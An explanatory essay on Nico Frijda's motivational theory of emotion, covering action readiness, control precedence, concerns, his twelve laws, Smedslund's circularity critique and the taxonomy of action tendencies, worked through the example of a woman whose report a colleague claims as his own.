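# Frijda's theory of emotion: action readiness, control precedence and the laws of emotion

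## Frijda's theory in outline

Nico Frijda (1927–2015) was a Dutch psychologist who held that an emotion is at its core a change in readiness to act. A frightened person is ready to get away and an angry one to oppose, and this readiness takes priority over whatever the person was doing before. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, calls Frijda's theory the most developed of the motivational theories, which identify an emotion with a state that moves the agent to act. She distinguishes these from feeling theories, which identify an emotion with the way bodily changes feel, and evaluative theories, which identify it with a judgement or perception that something is, say, dangerous or offensive.

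Frijda defined emotion in terms of what an agent is set to do, and he was happy to apply this definition to agents that have no human face and no words for their feelings, as it allows at least in principle. His collaborator Batja Mesquita recalls in *The legacy of Nico H. Frijda (1927–2015)* (2016) that on a camping trip he pointed out two mating dragonflies and argued, though she disagreed, that the male's desire was no different from human sexual desire. Levelt and de Swaan recount in *Nico Henri Frijda* (2016) that he had spent years simulating thought and memory as explicit procedures, and that he first treated emotion the same way in "Can computers feel?", a 1980 lecture to the Royal Netherlands Academy.

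### From faces to readiness

Frijda grew up in Amsterdam, the youngest child of a Jewish professor of economics. He had just turned thirteen when the Germans overran the Netherlands. Levelt and de Swaan write that in 1942 he saved his life by leaving a group of children who were walking to the theatre where the Germans assembled Jews for deportation. He then went into hiding, as did his parents and sister, each at a separate address. The police later jailed him under a false name in Leeuwarden, where he ran into his father. They pretended not to know each other. His father died in the gas chambers, and a firing squad shot his brother Leo for armed resistance.

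In an interview at 87 (Scarantino, 2014, *Nico Frijda*), Frijda traced his interest in emotions to the very different households that had hidden him, and then to falling in love at eighteen. He was surprised that being in love was a set of desires and inclinations to act more than a feeling, beginning with the desire to always be with the woman he loved. He also wondered how he could read her face so well, which became the subject of his first experiment.

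Around 1948 Frijda invited a fellow student to his home and filmed her face while he gave her nylon stockings or fresh strawberries, paid her compliments, set off a firecracker or let her gaze out of the window. He did the same with a second student. Then he showed the films, and stills of their high points, to other people and asked them to describe what the student had gone through. Researchers at the time usually gave viewers a list of emotion words, but Frijda let them write freely, and they hardly used emotion words. They described someone pulling back, or taking an interest in what she saw. He concluded that a face mainly shows how a person relates to something in their surroundings, whether they are opening up to it, closing down, trying to get nearer or holding back. He came to call the state behind such movements action readiness, and later found that the philosopher John Dewey had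 proposed the idea in 1895.

Frijda himself called the method informal and primitive, and two students in one living room are too little evidence to support a theory of emotion. Later work gave the theory some support. Mesquita describes a study that Frijda and Anna Tcherkassov published in 1997, in which viewers labelled faces as accurately with modes of readiness as with emotion words. Readiness is therefore a workable description of what people see in a face, but the study doesn't show that they see readiness rather than anger or fear.

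Frijda received his doctorate in 1956 with a thesis on understanding facial expressions and held a chair in Amsterdam from 1965 to 1992. He spent eight years on *The Emotions* (1986), the book that made him well known. He published an article on the laws of emotion in 1988 and expanded it into a book in 2007.

### The definition

Frijda wrote in *The Emotions* that "emotions are tendencies to establish, maintain, or disrupt a relationship with the environment". The relationship is to some object, person or event. Action readiness may also be a loss of inclination, as in apathy. Frijda called readiness with a definite aim an action tendency. Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, stresses that the end result, rather than the movements, defines the tendency. An angry person may shout, kick or turn her back, and all three can serve to hurt or intimidate the opponent.

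Action readiness alone is too broad to define emotion, since a typist is ready to type. Emotional readiness also has control precedence, meaning that it exerts control over behaviour and attention. It interrupts other activity, persists, and resumes after interruption. Scarantino sums up Frijda's thesis as the claim that emotions are states of action readiness with control precedence.

By the end of his life, Frijda's view was more careful than this summary. When Scarantino suggested to him in 2014 that emotions are action tendencies with control precedence, he replied that he did not exactly hold that view, because the word "emotion" has no agreed definition and refers loosely to a pattern of components, including appraisal, bodily change, feeling and action. He called readiness, one of these components, "the most directly consequential of all", because it is how an event comes to affect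 the world. In his last article, published posthumously, he went further and wrote that emotion "is not a fundamental functional category".

Frijda's criteria can therefore be used to determine whether an episode contains a change in readiness that takes control in the way he described, but whether the episode counts as an emotion also depends partly on how people use the word. He relied mainly on readiness because, in practice, the episodes that contain such a change are nearly the same ones that people call emotions. In *Laws* (2007), the opening chapter of the later book, he observed that people hesitate to speak of an emotion when an event doesn't change someone's inclinations to act, though he allowed a possible exception for emotions that works of art arouse.

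### From event to action

Suppose a woman is writing a report when she learns that a colleague has presented her work as his own. *Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014), a late article on impulses and their control, gives the fullest account of what should happen next according to Frijda's theory.

The process starts with an event. Here the event is a piece of news, but it could also be a sight, a memory or a thought.

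She then appraises the event, taking in what it means for her and what she can do about it. Most of this happens automatically, within a fraction of a second. She registers that the news is unpleasant, that another person is responsible and whether she can put it right. The central part of appraisal is whether the event helps or harms one of her concerns, the lasting preferences that make things matter to her. These may include recognition for her work and fair dealing. According to Frijda and colleagues, an event that touches no concern produces no change in readiness and so no emotion. If she did not care who got the credit, or about anything else the theft put at risk, she would have no emotional response to the news.

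Appraisal then changes her readiness. It determines whether something has to happen between her and the colleague, what that is, and how urgent it is. She is now set to oppose him, though she has not yet decided what to do and may not have moved at all. Frijda and colleagues suppose that such a state consists of preparations that stop short of movement: attention is turned towards the target, muscles and motor areas of the brain are partly primed, and relevant skills are easier to call on. A state of readiness can therefore exist without any visible act, and an observer may see only a frown or a slight backward tilt of the head.

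The change in readiness also takes precedence in controlling what she does. She stops making progress on the report and rereads the message, and when she goes back to her paragraph she finds herself composing a reply to him. As an example of persistence, Frijda and colleagues describe someone who keeps making reproaches after the offender has apologised, when the quarrel no longer serves any purpose.

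She then either acts or restrains herself. If she acts, she draws on what she knows how to do and what the situation offers. An open office door makes it easy to confront a colleague, while an angry email is more likely if the colleague is in another city. She can act without having formed a plan, because her appraisal of the event already gives her a purpose.

She may also do nothing. Frijda and colleagues argue that such restraint comes in large part from a second state of readiness competing with the first, whereas many psychologists attribute self-control to a reflective system that restrains an impulsive one. The woman may like the colleague, or dread a scene in front of her manager, and her readiness to keep the peace weakens her readiness to attack. Such mixtures are common. In a diary study that Frijda and colleagues cite, 31 per cent of the emotions people recorded involved more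 than one emotion at once. Looking calm is therefore poor evidence that a person has had no emotional reaction.

Feeling comes last in the outline. Frijda told Scarantino that feelings are largely the conscious reflection of states of readiness. According to Losonczy-Marshall's review, *Frijda, Nico H. The Laws of Emotion*, they come late because the woman's attention during the episode is on the colleague and what he did, and can turn to herself only afterwards. But Frijda also described readiness as something people feel as an urge while it lasts, so feeling does not always come last in time. He also thought that people can have an emotion without recognising it. His example was a person who shouts "I am not angry" while slamming the door.

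The sequence is idealised in another way too. Levelt and de Swaan describe a process that the agent monitors and adjusts at every stage. Mesquita also reports that in the early 1990s Frijda came to think that much of what people call appraisal is part of the emotion's content and comes after its cause. Sudden pain may be enough to start anger, while the thought that someone caused it deliberately forms after the anger has begun. The woman's conviction that her colleague planned the theft for months could arise in this way, so her later account of what made her angry is not a reliable guide to the cause.

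### The principle of passion and the twelve laws

Before stating his laws in the 2007 book, Frijda defined the emotions they cover in what he called the principle of passion. According to this principle, many human and animal processes show states of readiness, and feelings of readiness, that aim to achieve, maintain, reduce or end a relationship to a particular object or event. These states arise involuntarily. They appear set on completing their aim despite delays and difficulties, and they tend to take precedence over ongoing behaviour and over interference from elsewhere. The short formula, readiness with control precedence, omits only the involuntariness, illustrated by the woman who did not decide to be set against her colleague.

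Frijda first set out the laws in his 1988 paper, *The Laws of Emotion*, and changed them little in the book. The table lists them in plain words.

| Law | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Situational meaning | Emotions arise from what a situation means to the agent, and different meanings bring different emotions. |
| Concern | Emotions arise when an event matters to the agent's goals, motives or concerns. |
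| Apparent reality | Events arouse emotion when the agent takes them to be real, and the more real they seem, the stronger the emotion. |
| Change | Actual or expected changes for better or worse arouse emotion more than steady good or bad conditions do. |
| Habituation | Pleasures that continue wear off, and hardships that continue lose their sting. |
| Comparative feeling | The strength of an emotion depends on what the agent compares the event with. |
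| Hedonic asymmetry | Pleasure needs change and fades with constant satisfaction; pain can last as long as its cause. |
| Conservation of emotional momentum | An event keeps its power to arouse emotion indefinitely unless repeated exposure wears that power down. |
| Closure | An agent in an emotion tends to treat its object as all-important and to disregard other goals. |
| Care for consequence | Every emotional impulse brings a second impulse, which tends to modify it in view of what may follow. |
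| Lightest load | Where a situation allows several views, the agent tends towards the one that hurts least. |
| Greatest gain | Where a situation allows several views, the agent tends towards the one with the most emotional gain. |

Frijda knew that "law" was a strong word for these regularities. He admitted in the 1988 article that the evidence for some was much better than for others, and that the list was in large part a programme of research. In *Laws* he placed them midway between strict laws and what the social theorist Jon Elster calls mechanisms. In Elster's example, oppression sometimes breeds conformity and sometimes revolt, and often one can tell which only afterwards. Frijda thought his regularities were firmer than that, but none of them is quantitative. The law of habituation, for instance, doesn't predict how many days the woman's anger will take to fade. Critics have also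 objected that the laws are true by definition, and Frijda answered this objection in the book.

Frijda also regarded the list as open. In 2014 he named situational meaning as the major law, with concern second, and suggested that there might be a further law of traumatisation, covering single events, such as a profound humiliation, that a person may never get over.

### What a judge has to ask

The definition and the laws bear differently on a particular case. The definition fixes what to look for. The laws describe how an emotion behaves once it exists, so a response that breaks several of them gives reason to doubt the first verdict, though loose regularities cannot overturn it on their own. Anyone who wants to know whether the woman's episode was an emotion by Frijda's criteria therefore has to settle the following, in this order:

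1. What does she care about that the news affects, and how can one tell without simply inferring it from her reaction?
2. What is she now ready to do, or no longer inclined to do, in relation to her colleague?
3. Does that readiness take control from the report she was writing, keep it, and take it again after an interruption?
4. Could something other than emotion explain the priority, such as a deadline for complaints, and could she be having an emotion that never interrupts her work?
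5. Does the response change with time, repetition and comparison roughly as the laws lead one to expect?
6. Would it weaken if the theft came to seem less real to her, for instance if the story turned out to be a rumour?
7. How much weight does her own description of what she felt deserve, given everything she did?

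## Finding out what the agent is concerned about

According to Frijda, the news about the report could upset the woman only because it affected one of her concerns, so anyone judging the episode has to find out which one. To explain her fury by saying that she cares about credit, they need evidence of that concern besides the fury itself. Inferring the concern from the fury alone is quicker, but it makes the explanation circular.

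### What a concern is

Den Uyl and Frijda's *Mood, Emotion and Action* (1984) defines a concern as a disposition to prefer certain states of the world over others. A concern can exist for years without showing, like the fragility of a glass. *Appraisal theory of emotions*, a summary from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), describes concerns as silent while conditions stay within reasonable bounds. The woman may have worked for ten years without thinking about credit, because her name was always on what she wrote.

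Den Uyl and Frijda also proposed how an event could activate a concern. They wrote each concern as a rule for a computer program, an approach that Frijda's group later developed in a working program, ACRES. One half of the rule describes the preferred state, and the program compares this with its current interpretation of the situation. An event that agrees with the preferred state produces a positive emotion, and one that conflicts with it produces a negative emotion. An event that is relevant to the concern but does not clearly do either produces attention and interest. The other half of the rule raises or lowers particular action tendencies, the general readiness to act, or the inhibition of action. Until an event matches the rule, the concern has no effect on any of these and need not involve any feeling or thought.

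A concern usually outlasts a current goal. The woman's goal of finishing the report by Friday ends when she finishes it or Friday passes. Her preference for getting credit for her work has no end point, and it can give rise to one goal after another. People also pursue goals they hardly care about, such as filling in a form someone has put in front of them, and they can drop these without any emotion. The literature doesn't strictly separate the two, however. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors et al., 2013), which Frijda co-wrote, counts current goals as concerns, along with needs, attachments, values and beliefs, because it treats everything a person cares about as a concern. To tell the two apart, a judge can ask whether the agent would still care about the outcome if someone cancelled the task.

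A concern can take the form of a desire after an event affects it. OFAI notes that people may have an unfulfilled concern without knowing it until an event or a thought makes them aware of it as a desire. The woman may discover how much she wants her name on the report only when it is gone.

An emotion is an episode, while a concern persists and can give rise to many different emotions. Someone who loves a child is afraid when the child runs into the road, proud at the school play and angry at a bully. They still love the child on an afternoon when they feel none of these emotions.

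Frijda and colleagues list a wide range of possible concerns, including conditions vital to survival, attachments, and values such as knowing the truth, self-esteem, belonging to a group, the well-being of others and finding meaning in life. They add that how strongly these values motivate people varies considerably between cultures. OFAI's *Principled background* gives plainer examples, including curiosity, familiarity and control.

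In *The Emotions*, Frijda distinguished surface concerns from source concerns. A surface concern is about a particular thing, such as a person or project. A source concern is more general, such as safety, esteem or attachment, and explains why the particular thing matters. The woman's surface concern may be the report, but she could care about it for different reasons. If she wants her colleagues' esteem, the theft is a slight. If she needs a promotion to keep her house, the theft is closer to a threat, and fear would be as natural a response as anger.

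One way to find the source is to ask whether a substitute would satisfy the person. If a prominent credit on the next report would satisfy her, esteem is a likely source. This test has limits, though, because people can come to care about a particular thing for itself. Parents who lose a child do not want another child in its place, even if another child would satisfy a general need for attachment.

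### How one event produces different emotions

Two of Frijda's laws connect concerns with emotions. The law of concern ties emotions to events that matter to the agent, and so explains why there is an emotion at all. Frijda left this law unchanged in 2007. The law of situational meaning, which he reworded, explains which emotion it is. In 1988 he wrote that emotions arise in response to the "meaning structures" of situations, and that different structures give rise to different emotions. In *Laws* he wrote that emotions arise in response to patterns of information that represent what the situation means, and that different meanings bring different emotions only "in principle".

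Frijda wrote that the law of situational meaning, in its simplest form, works like a device with an input and an output. Loss produces grief, and frustration or offence produces anger. The news about the report could be any of these inputs. If the woman cares about recognition, blames her colleague and thinks she can still have the record corrected, she will probably be angry. If the colleague is her oldest friend and she takes the theft to mean that the friendship is over for good, she will grieve for the friend she has lost. If she is about to leave the profession, had meant to throw the report away and hardly knows the man, she may feel nothing.

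Appraisal can change the emotion even when the concern stays the same. According to Moors and colleagues, most appraisal theories agree that the emotion depends on whether the event bears on a concern, whether it helps or harms that concern, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and whether the person can do anything about it. Suppose the woman decides that she brought the theft on herself by circulating an unsigned draft. She still cares about recognition, but now she may be ashamed rather than angry. Moors and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Imada and Ellsworth in which Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others and feel anger. Appraisal theorists therefore expect appraisals to have a stable link to emotions, even though the same event can lead to different ones.

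A case from den Uyl and Frijda shows why a judge should also identify the object of each concern. Two mothers are watching a big boy, Sam, hit a smaller boy, Johnny. Johnny's mother is angry with Sam and sympathises with Johnny, and she can act on both emotions by getting Sam away from her son. Sam's mother might be angry with Sam for dirtying his clothes but sympathise with his show of strength, so she is inclined both to attack him and to support him. A list of emotion words would describe both women as angry and sympathetic, but would not show that only Sam's mother is in conflict with herself. Den Uyl and Frijda used the case to criticise a model by Bower and Cohen, which recorded a person's emotional state as levels of activation for emotions such as "anger" and "sympathy", without recording where the activation came from.

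Frijda gave two reasons for adding "in principle". The agent may have too little information, especially when something happens fast and unexpectedly, or the information may fit several emotions. When it fits several, the agent feels the one they were already inclined to feel. Pain, for instance, can make people angry, sad, disgusted or afraid, but it makes them angry more readily if they already are or recently were. So if the woman had just come from a quarrel about something else, her anger would be weaker evidence of how she saw the theft.

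Such exceptions are partly why Frijda compared his laws with Elster's mechanisms, patterns that operate under conditions nobody can fully specify in advance. If someone loudly cries wolf, he wrote, most people become afraid, but some shrug and others get angry at the person for stirring up trouble. He claimed somewhat more for his own regularities, because he believed that strict causal laws lay underneath them. To show how, he borrowed a parable from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. An ant follows a simple rule for heading to water, but pebbles and gusts of wind keep turning it aside, so its path looks erratic.

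Frijda thought that many more influences act at once in emotions and feed back on one another. He expected dynamic systems theory, which studies such processes, to be the right framework for the underlying laws, but he did not formulate those laws himself. The ant example therefore shows only that erratic behaviour is compatible with strict laws, not that emotions follow any. For the judge, this means that the law of situational meaning indicates which emotion to expect, and one surprising reaction does not refute it.

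### Looking for evidence outside the episode

Frijda knew that concerns are hard to observe directly. Frijda and colleagues write that an event's bearing on a concern becomes apparent mainly afterwards, once the event has struck the person as good or bad and the person's readiness has changed. They add that people often do not know why they love or dislike something. The woman's own account of what she cares about is therefore useful but not sufficient, and what she did on other occasions is better evidence.

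Her past choices are a good place to start, particularly those where she had to choose between credit and something else she wanted. Perhaps she once turned down better-paid work because it would have appeared under someone else's name. A choice in which she gave up nothing would reveal much less. Effort that nobody required of her can also be informative, such as spending an evening checking that a list of contributors was right. The things she protects even when doing so could hurt her can be informative too. If she risked a quarrel with an editor to keep her name on an article, she probably cared about having it there.

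A judge can also look at how she responded to other threats to the same thing, such as when a publisher left her name off a title page. Even if that response was itself an emotion, using it isn't circular, because it comes from a different episode. The judge can use the concern inferred from it to predict her response to the stolen report, and that prediction can be wrong.

It helps to write the prediction down before looking at the reaction, or to have someone who doesn't know how she reacted review the record of her past behaviour. Otherwise it is easy to remember the choices that fit her anger and forget the others.

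The evidence should also separate one possible concern from another. The woman might have been upset about recognition, about fair dealing or about her relationship with this colleague, and the theft threatened all three. Other events would threaten only one or two of them:

| If she mainly cares about | A printing error removes her name | The colleague steals a stranger's work | The colleague breaks a private promise to her |
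|---|---|---|---|
| recognition | upset | little reaction | little reaction |
| fair dealing | little reaction | upset | upset |
| her relationship with the colleague | little reaction | perhaps disappointed in him | upset |

These predictions are rough because people often have several concerns at once. But if she was calm about the printing error and indignant on behalf of the stranger, a judge should doubt that recognition was her main concern, however often she mentions her missing name.

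The judge needs to compare the woman's reactions with her reactions to things that do not threaten the supposed concern, because a mood can make a person react more strongly to everything. Den Uyl and Frijda describe an experiment by Johnson and Tversky (1983) in which people read a detailed story about a single death and then estimated how many people die from various causes. Their estimates were considerably higher than a control group's, but the increase was no greater for risks related to the story than for unrelated ones. Den Uyl and Frijda concluded that a mood changes the settings of the whole system rather than activating particular topics in memory. If the woman snapped at everyone that week, her outburst at the colleague is weaker evidence of what she values than it would be in an ordinary week.

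A missing reaction to news is harder to interpret. The person may not care, but may also not have taken in the news, or may have appraised it as harmless. Frijda and colleagues say that a reaction also requires engagement, a general capacity to take an interest in things. They connect engagement with neurotransmitters such as dopamine, and note that a drastic loss of dopamine, as in Parkinson's disease, makes patients passive and unresponsive. Readiness to act can also nearly vanish when someone finds an event unbearable but sees no way to change it. Evidence from before the event can distinguish such a person, who does nothing because the event matters so much, from someone who never cared.

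None of this evidence depends on speech, so a judge can look for it in an animal, or in a trained model whose choices require it to give something up. The evidence cannot show for certain what an agent cares about. The woman might have fought the editor on principle, or kept dated drafts because her employer required them. But the more varied the evidence is, the harder it is to explain all of it without supposing she cares about credit.

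### Could the laws turn out to be false?

The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund raised a more general form of the worry about circularity. In *Are Frijda's “Laws of Emotion” Empirical?* (1992), he argued that all twelve laws follow from plausible definitions of the words involved, together with assumptions that nobody can meaningfully deny, and so none of them is a discovery about people.

The law of concern might be derived in this way. Suppose that by "emotion" people mean, among other things, a response to something that matters to the person, and that mattering to a person just means touching one of their concerns. Then we can know without an experiment that emotions arise from events that touch concerns. Tappolet lends this some plausibility in an encyclopaedia article, which starts by explaining emotions partly as things caused by what is of concern to individuals.

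Smedslund thought that the laws were necessarily true, not false or useless, and that psychologists had misunderstood the evidence for them. If a survey of bachelors found a married one, people would look for a mistake in the survey rather than announce an exception to the rule that bachelors are unmarried. Smedslund held that, in the same way, results that agree with Frijda's laws show only that the researchers' methods were adequate, and results that disagree show that the methods were faulty. He wanted psychologists to state their definitions and assumptions formally, partly so that they would stop spending resources testing propositions that could not be false.

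Frijda defended the empirical status of the laws in a reply the same year and addressed the charge again in *Laws*. There he conceded that circularity was a real risk, because most definitions of emotion contain some interpretation. He even began with a definition he called obviously circular, in which emotions are responses to events that are important to someone and change what that person is doing or feeling. But this was only a starting point. Researchers can then examine what these responses consist of, which other events cause them and what else tends to occur with them, and so gradually arrive at a description of the response that does not mention importance.

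Frijda thought the description they would arrive at was action readiness. People report urges to retaliate or approach, and observers can see that someone is set to flee or embrace. None of these observations requires knowing what the person cares about. If emotion means this kind of readiness, the claim that emotions arise from concerns connects two separate things and could be false.

Suppose the woman is plainly set against her colleague and keeps returning to the matter, but a thorough search finds nothing the theft could have threatened. She has always given credit away cheerfully, she is indifferent to fairness, she barely knows the man and her job is safe. Smedslund would have to say that the search missed something or that she is not really having an emotion. Frijda's later view lets us say consistently that she has an emotion no concern explains. This is an advantage, because the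 case can then count against the law.

Yet Frijda's reply explains only how to identify the emotion independently of the concern. It leaves open how to identify the concern, and he was not strict about this himself. In 1988 he wrote that every emotion hides a concern, which encourages researchers to assume a hidden one whenever they cannot find one. The law of concern then again cannot be refuted, even though it is no longer true by definition. It can be tested only if researchers look for concerns in the way described above and accept that they may not find one. Frijda did not say how thorough a search would have to be before its failure counted against the law.

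The law of situational meaning is somewhat easier to test, but only once researchers specify the meanings. In its general form it is nearly empty, because one can always say that two people who had different emotions saw different meanings in the event. If a log file shows the woman that a clerk swapped the names by accident, her readiness to oppose the colleague should weaken, and researchers can check that she believes the log without asking whether she is still angry. Research on infants offers a similar test. According to Moors and colleagues, the general distress of young infants separates into sadness and anger when they become able to perceive who or what caused an event, and researchers can assess that ability separately from the emotions.

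Moors and colleagues also report that most appraisal theorists accept that the changes in readiness, body or feeling that make up an emotional episode sometimes have causes other than appraisal. If specialists can accept such cases without contradicting themselves, it is hard to argue that the law follows from the meaning of the word "emotion". Smedslund could answer that such episodes are not emotions in the ordinary sense, but he would need a reason that doesn't just repeat the law.

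The law of closure says that an agent in an emotion treats the emotion's object as all-important and disregards other goals. Frijda's reply makes this law look more like a tautology than before, because if an emotion is by definition a state of readiness that takes precedence over other activity, much of the law follows directly from the definition.

The charge is weakest against the laws about time, repetition and comparison, because researchers can measure these three things without first deciding what a person cares about. Hedonic asymmetry is perhaps the clearest example. Suppose the woman gets her credit back and is delighted. The law predicts that her delight will fade as she grows used to being credited, whereas her resentment could have lasted as long as the wrong did. Smedslund claimed to derive this law too, but the derivation would need a premise about how people adapt to pleasure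 and pain, and someone could deny that premise without misusing any word. We can easily imagine a person who stays delighted for years and gets over every injury in a week. She would be a counterexample to the law, and nobody would have to conclude that her delight was not a pleasure.

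## Identifying the kind of action readiness

The woman's concern for recognition explains why the stolen report could upset her, but not what she is ready to do about it. She might be ready to oppose her colleague, avoid him or win back his good opinion, or she might have lost the will to do anything. Frijda thought that kinds of emotion differ mainly in this readiness, so a judge who has identified the concern still has to find out which kind of readiness the news produced.

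### Frijda's list

In *The Emotions*, Frijda listed a number of action tendencies, along with several states of readiness that have no particular aim. OFAI's *Emotion categorization (N.Frijda)* gives his names for them and the emotion he paired with each. These are the tendencies, with their aims in plain words:

| Action tendency | What the agent is set to bring about | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | getting to the object | desire |
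| Avoidance | being out of the object's reach | fear |
| Being-with | staying in contact with the object | confidence |
| Attending | finding out what the object is | interest |
| Rejecting | getting the object away | disgust |
| Non-attending | having nothing to do with the object | indifference |
| Opposing (Frijda's "agonistic") | removing an obstruction | anger |
| Interrupting | stopping to take in something new | surprise |
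| Dominating | keeping control | arrogance |
| Submitting | easing pressure by giving way | humility |

The remaining states raise, lower or block an agent's general readiness to act:

| Mode of activation or inhibition | What the agent is like | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Free activation | lively and open to anything, as in exuberance | joy |
| Excitement | ready to act without knowing what to do | excitement |
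| Bound activation | putting energy into an aim it already has | effort |
| Inhibition | holding action back, as in tenseness | anxiety |
| Inactivity | at rest | contentment |
| Deactivation | no longer inclined to do anything, as in apathy | sorrow |

Frijda put joy and sorrow among the states without an aim because he thought they don't have a goal in the way that fear and anger do. Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, contrasts him here with the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who had tied joy to reproduction and sorrow to deprivation. Plutchik described anger as a tendency to destroy, whereas Frijda preferred "attack", because angry people yell, slander or go to the police far more often than they destroy anything.

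Paul Ekman, best known for his work on facial expressions, doubted that every emotion has its own action tendency. To illustrate the doubt, Scarantino asks what joy at a gorgeous sunset inclines people to do, and whether other joys incline them to do the same thing. Frijda answered in part that people can be ready for mental activity. Someone moved by a painting is ready to keep contemplating it and to recall it later, and someone who regrets a decision is ready to keep imagining how things might have gone. This lets the theory cover more emotions, but once the list includes aimless activity, inactivity and thought, an observer can find some mode of readiness in almost any waking moment. Finding one is informative only if it is fairly specific and the event caused it.

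The kind of action readiness does not always determine an emotion's name. OFAI quotes Frijda as saying that people define some emotions primarily by their object, and that nobody can recognise these from expressive behaviour alone. Jealousy, for example, requires a rival, whatever the jealous person is inclined to do.

In 2011 Frijda and Gerrod Parrott loosened the pairing further. According to Scarantino, they allowed that one emotion can involve different modes of readiness and that one mode can belong to different emotions. They included readiness to submit in shame, awe, admiration and respect, among others. An ashamed person gives way to avoid rejection by a group, while a person in awe gives way to show that they will not challenge something powerful. If the woman is ready to give way to her colleague, a judge can narrow down the possible emotions but still needs to know how she sees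 the situation.

The list also reflects the lives of creatures with bodies, companions and rivals. OFAI's *Threefold use of emotions* uses the list to classify the behaviour of artificial agents, and suggests deriving the classes from an analysis of the agent's environment. For instance, a program that never deals with anyone more powerful has little use for submission.

### Inferring an aim from varied actions

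A single movement rarely reveals its aim. Frijda and colleagues point out that an animal can bite to eat or to harm. An animal that does nothing is even harder to interpret. Eder and Rothermund (2013) note in *Emotional Action* that it may be freezing in fear, startled, disoriented or uninterested.

Frijda and colleagues call actions equifunctional when they have an equivalent effect, and hold that observers infer a motive from seeing a variety of such actions. A frightened person may run, hide behind a barrier or throw an obstacle in the way of whatever is coming, all of which offer protection from the danger. A person charmed by someone may kiss them, bring them flowers or say something tender, all of which may keep that person near.

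A judge should therefore watch what the woman does when her first attempt is blocked. Suppose she writes an angry email and the mail server is down. She might then walk to her colleague's office, complain to a manager or tell others what he did. These actions involve different movements, but they all oppose him. If she wanted to get away from him, she would be more likely to take another lift or ask to work from home. It also helps to notice what makes her stop. She was probably set on recovering her credit if she stops once the title page is corrected, and on hurting him if she carries on until he has been embarrassed in public.

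Variation also helps to distinguish a tendency from a reflex. Eder and Rothermund retell Charles Darwin's story of putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the London Zoo, determined not to start back. When the snake struck, he jumped a yard or two backwards. The jump by itself is poor evidence of an action tendency, because Frijda held that "action readiness only exists to the extent that inhibition can block action execution". There would be better evidence if Darwin had then kept his distance from the glass, or looked at the snake only from behind a friend. Ridderinkhof (2017), in *Emotion in Action*, similarly distinguishes emotional acts from hard-wired and overlearned responses, which can also take an agent away from something undesirable, but without the appraisal, motive and readiness that characterise emotional acts.

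Aims are difficult to infer because observers can fit almost any set of actions to one aim if they describe the aim loosely enough. A caged rat that receives a painful shock may fight, flee or freeze. Eder and Rothermund object that calling all three responses defensive does not help explain why the rat did one rather than another. They add, following the psychologist James Russell, that observers can call a response defensive only if they have already interpreted the situation as dangerous. Elliot, Eder and Harmon-Jones (2013) similarly warn that definitions of approach and avoidance can become circular unless researchers have independent indicators of what is rewarding or punishing.

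This resembles the problem of inferring a concern from the emotion it is supposed to explain, and the remedy is similar. Scarantino argues that theorists need to predict which actions would express a tendency in a given context and which would be incompatible with it. For example, a judge could write down in advance that if the woman recommended her colleague for promotion, this would count against a readiness to oppose him.

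### Asking people what they were ready to do

The most direct way to test the taxonomy is to ask people about their own emotions. In a 1987 study, Frijda gave participants 30 emotion words and asked them to rate remembered or imagined experiences of each emotion on 16 modes of readiness. The participants largely agreed about which modes went with which emotions. People also tended to find emotions with similar readiness profiles intuitively similar. The modes of readiness correlated strongly with particular patterns of appraisal.

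This last result raises the possibility that readiness merely repeats what appraisal already reveals. If people who blamed someone were always ready to oppose them, a judge who knew about the blame would learn nothing from the readiness. *Relations among emotion, appraisal, and emotional action readiness* (Frijda, Kuipers and ter Schure, 1989) reports two studies that examined both across 32 emotional states. Participants recalled times they had been in these states and answered a questionnaire about how they had appraised each event and what they had been ready to do. Appraisal and readiness each distinguished between emotions, and their contributions were partly independent, so the two together distinguished emotions better than either did alone. Patterns of appraisal also predicted particular modes of readiness, as they should if appraisal produces readiness.

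Roseman, Wiest and Swartz (1994), in *Phenomenology, Behaviors, and Goals Differentiate Discrete Emotions*, asked people to recall experiences of particular negative emotions. They found that these emotions differed in their characteristic goals as well as in feelings, thoughts, action tendencies and actions. According to Scarantino, Roseman uses "action tendency" for fairly concrete behaviours, such as yelling or hitting in anger, and calls the broader aim of hurting whoever is in the way an "emotivational goal". What Frijda called an action tendency is often closer to Roseman's goal, which matters when comparing their studies.

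Later research compared cultures. In *Emotion is for doing*, Fontaine and Scherer took 16 action tendencies from Frijda's theory and asked people in 34 samples to rate how well each tendency fitted the meaning of 24 emotion words. The ratings varied mainly along three dimensions. The strongest ran from defensive to appetitive tendencies, and the other two ran from disengagement to intervention and from submission to attack.

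A supplement to their chapter, *Averaged factor scores of the 24 emotion terms*, gives the position of each word on the three dimensions. Some of these positions are:

| Emotion word | Defensive (−) to appetitive (+) | Disengagement (−) to intervention (+) | Submission (−) to attack (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −0.46 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
| irritation | −0.55 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| hate | −0.37 | 0.34 | 1.68 |
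| fear | −0.83 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| despair | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| guilt | −0.92 | −0.15 | −1.27 |
| interest | 0.96 | 1.43 | −0.60 |
| happiness | 1.65 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

Anger is far from fear and guilt on the dimension of submission and attack, but close to irritation and hate on all three dimensions. If the woman is clearly set to attack, a judge can be fairly confident that she is not simply afraid or guilty, but cannot tell from her readiness whether she is angry with her colleague or hates him.

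However, when people in these studies describe a past emotion, their answers may reflect what the emotion word implies rather than what they were ready to do at the time. Anyone who knows the word "fear", for example, knows that frightened people want to get away. The 1987 study accepted imagined experiences, and Fontaine and Scherer asked directly about the meanings of words, yet both found distinct patterns of readiness. Such patterns would therefore appear in questionnaires even if nobody remembered their own readiness accurately.

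The reports still have some value, since emotion words presumably got their meanings partly from the way emotional people behave. But researchers who want to know whether readiness really differs from one emotion to another need to measure it without relying on emotion words.

### Timing approach and avoidance

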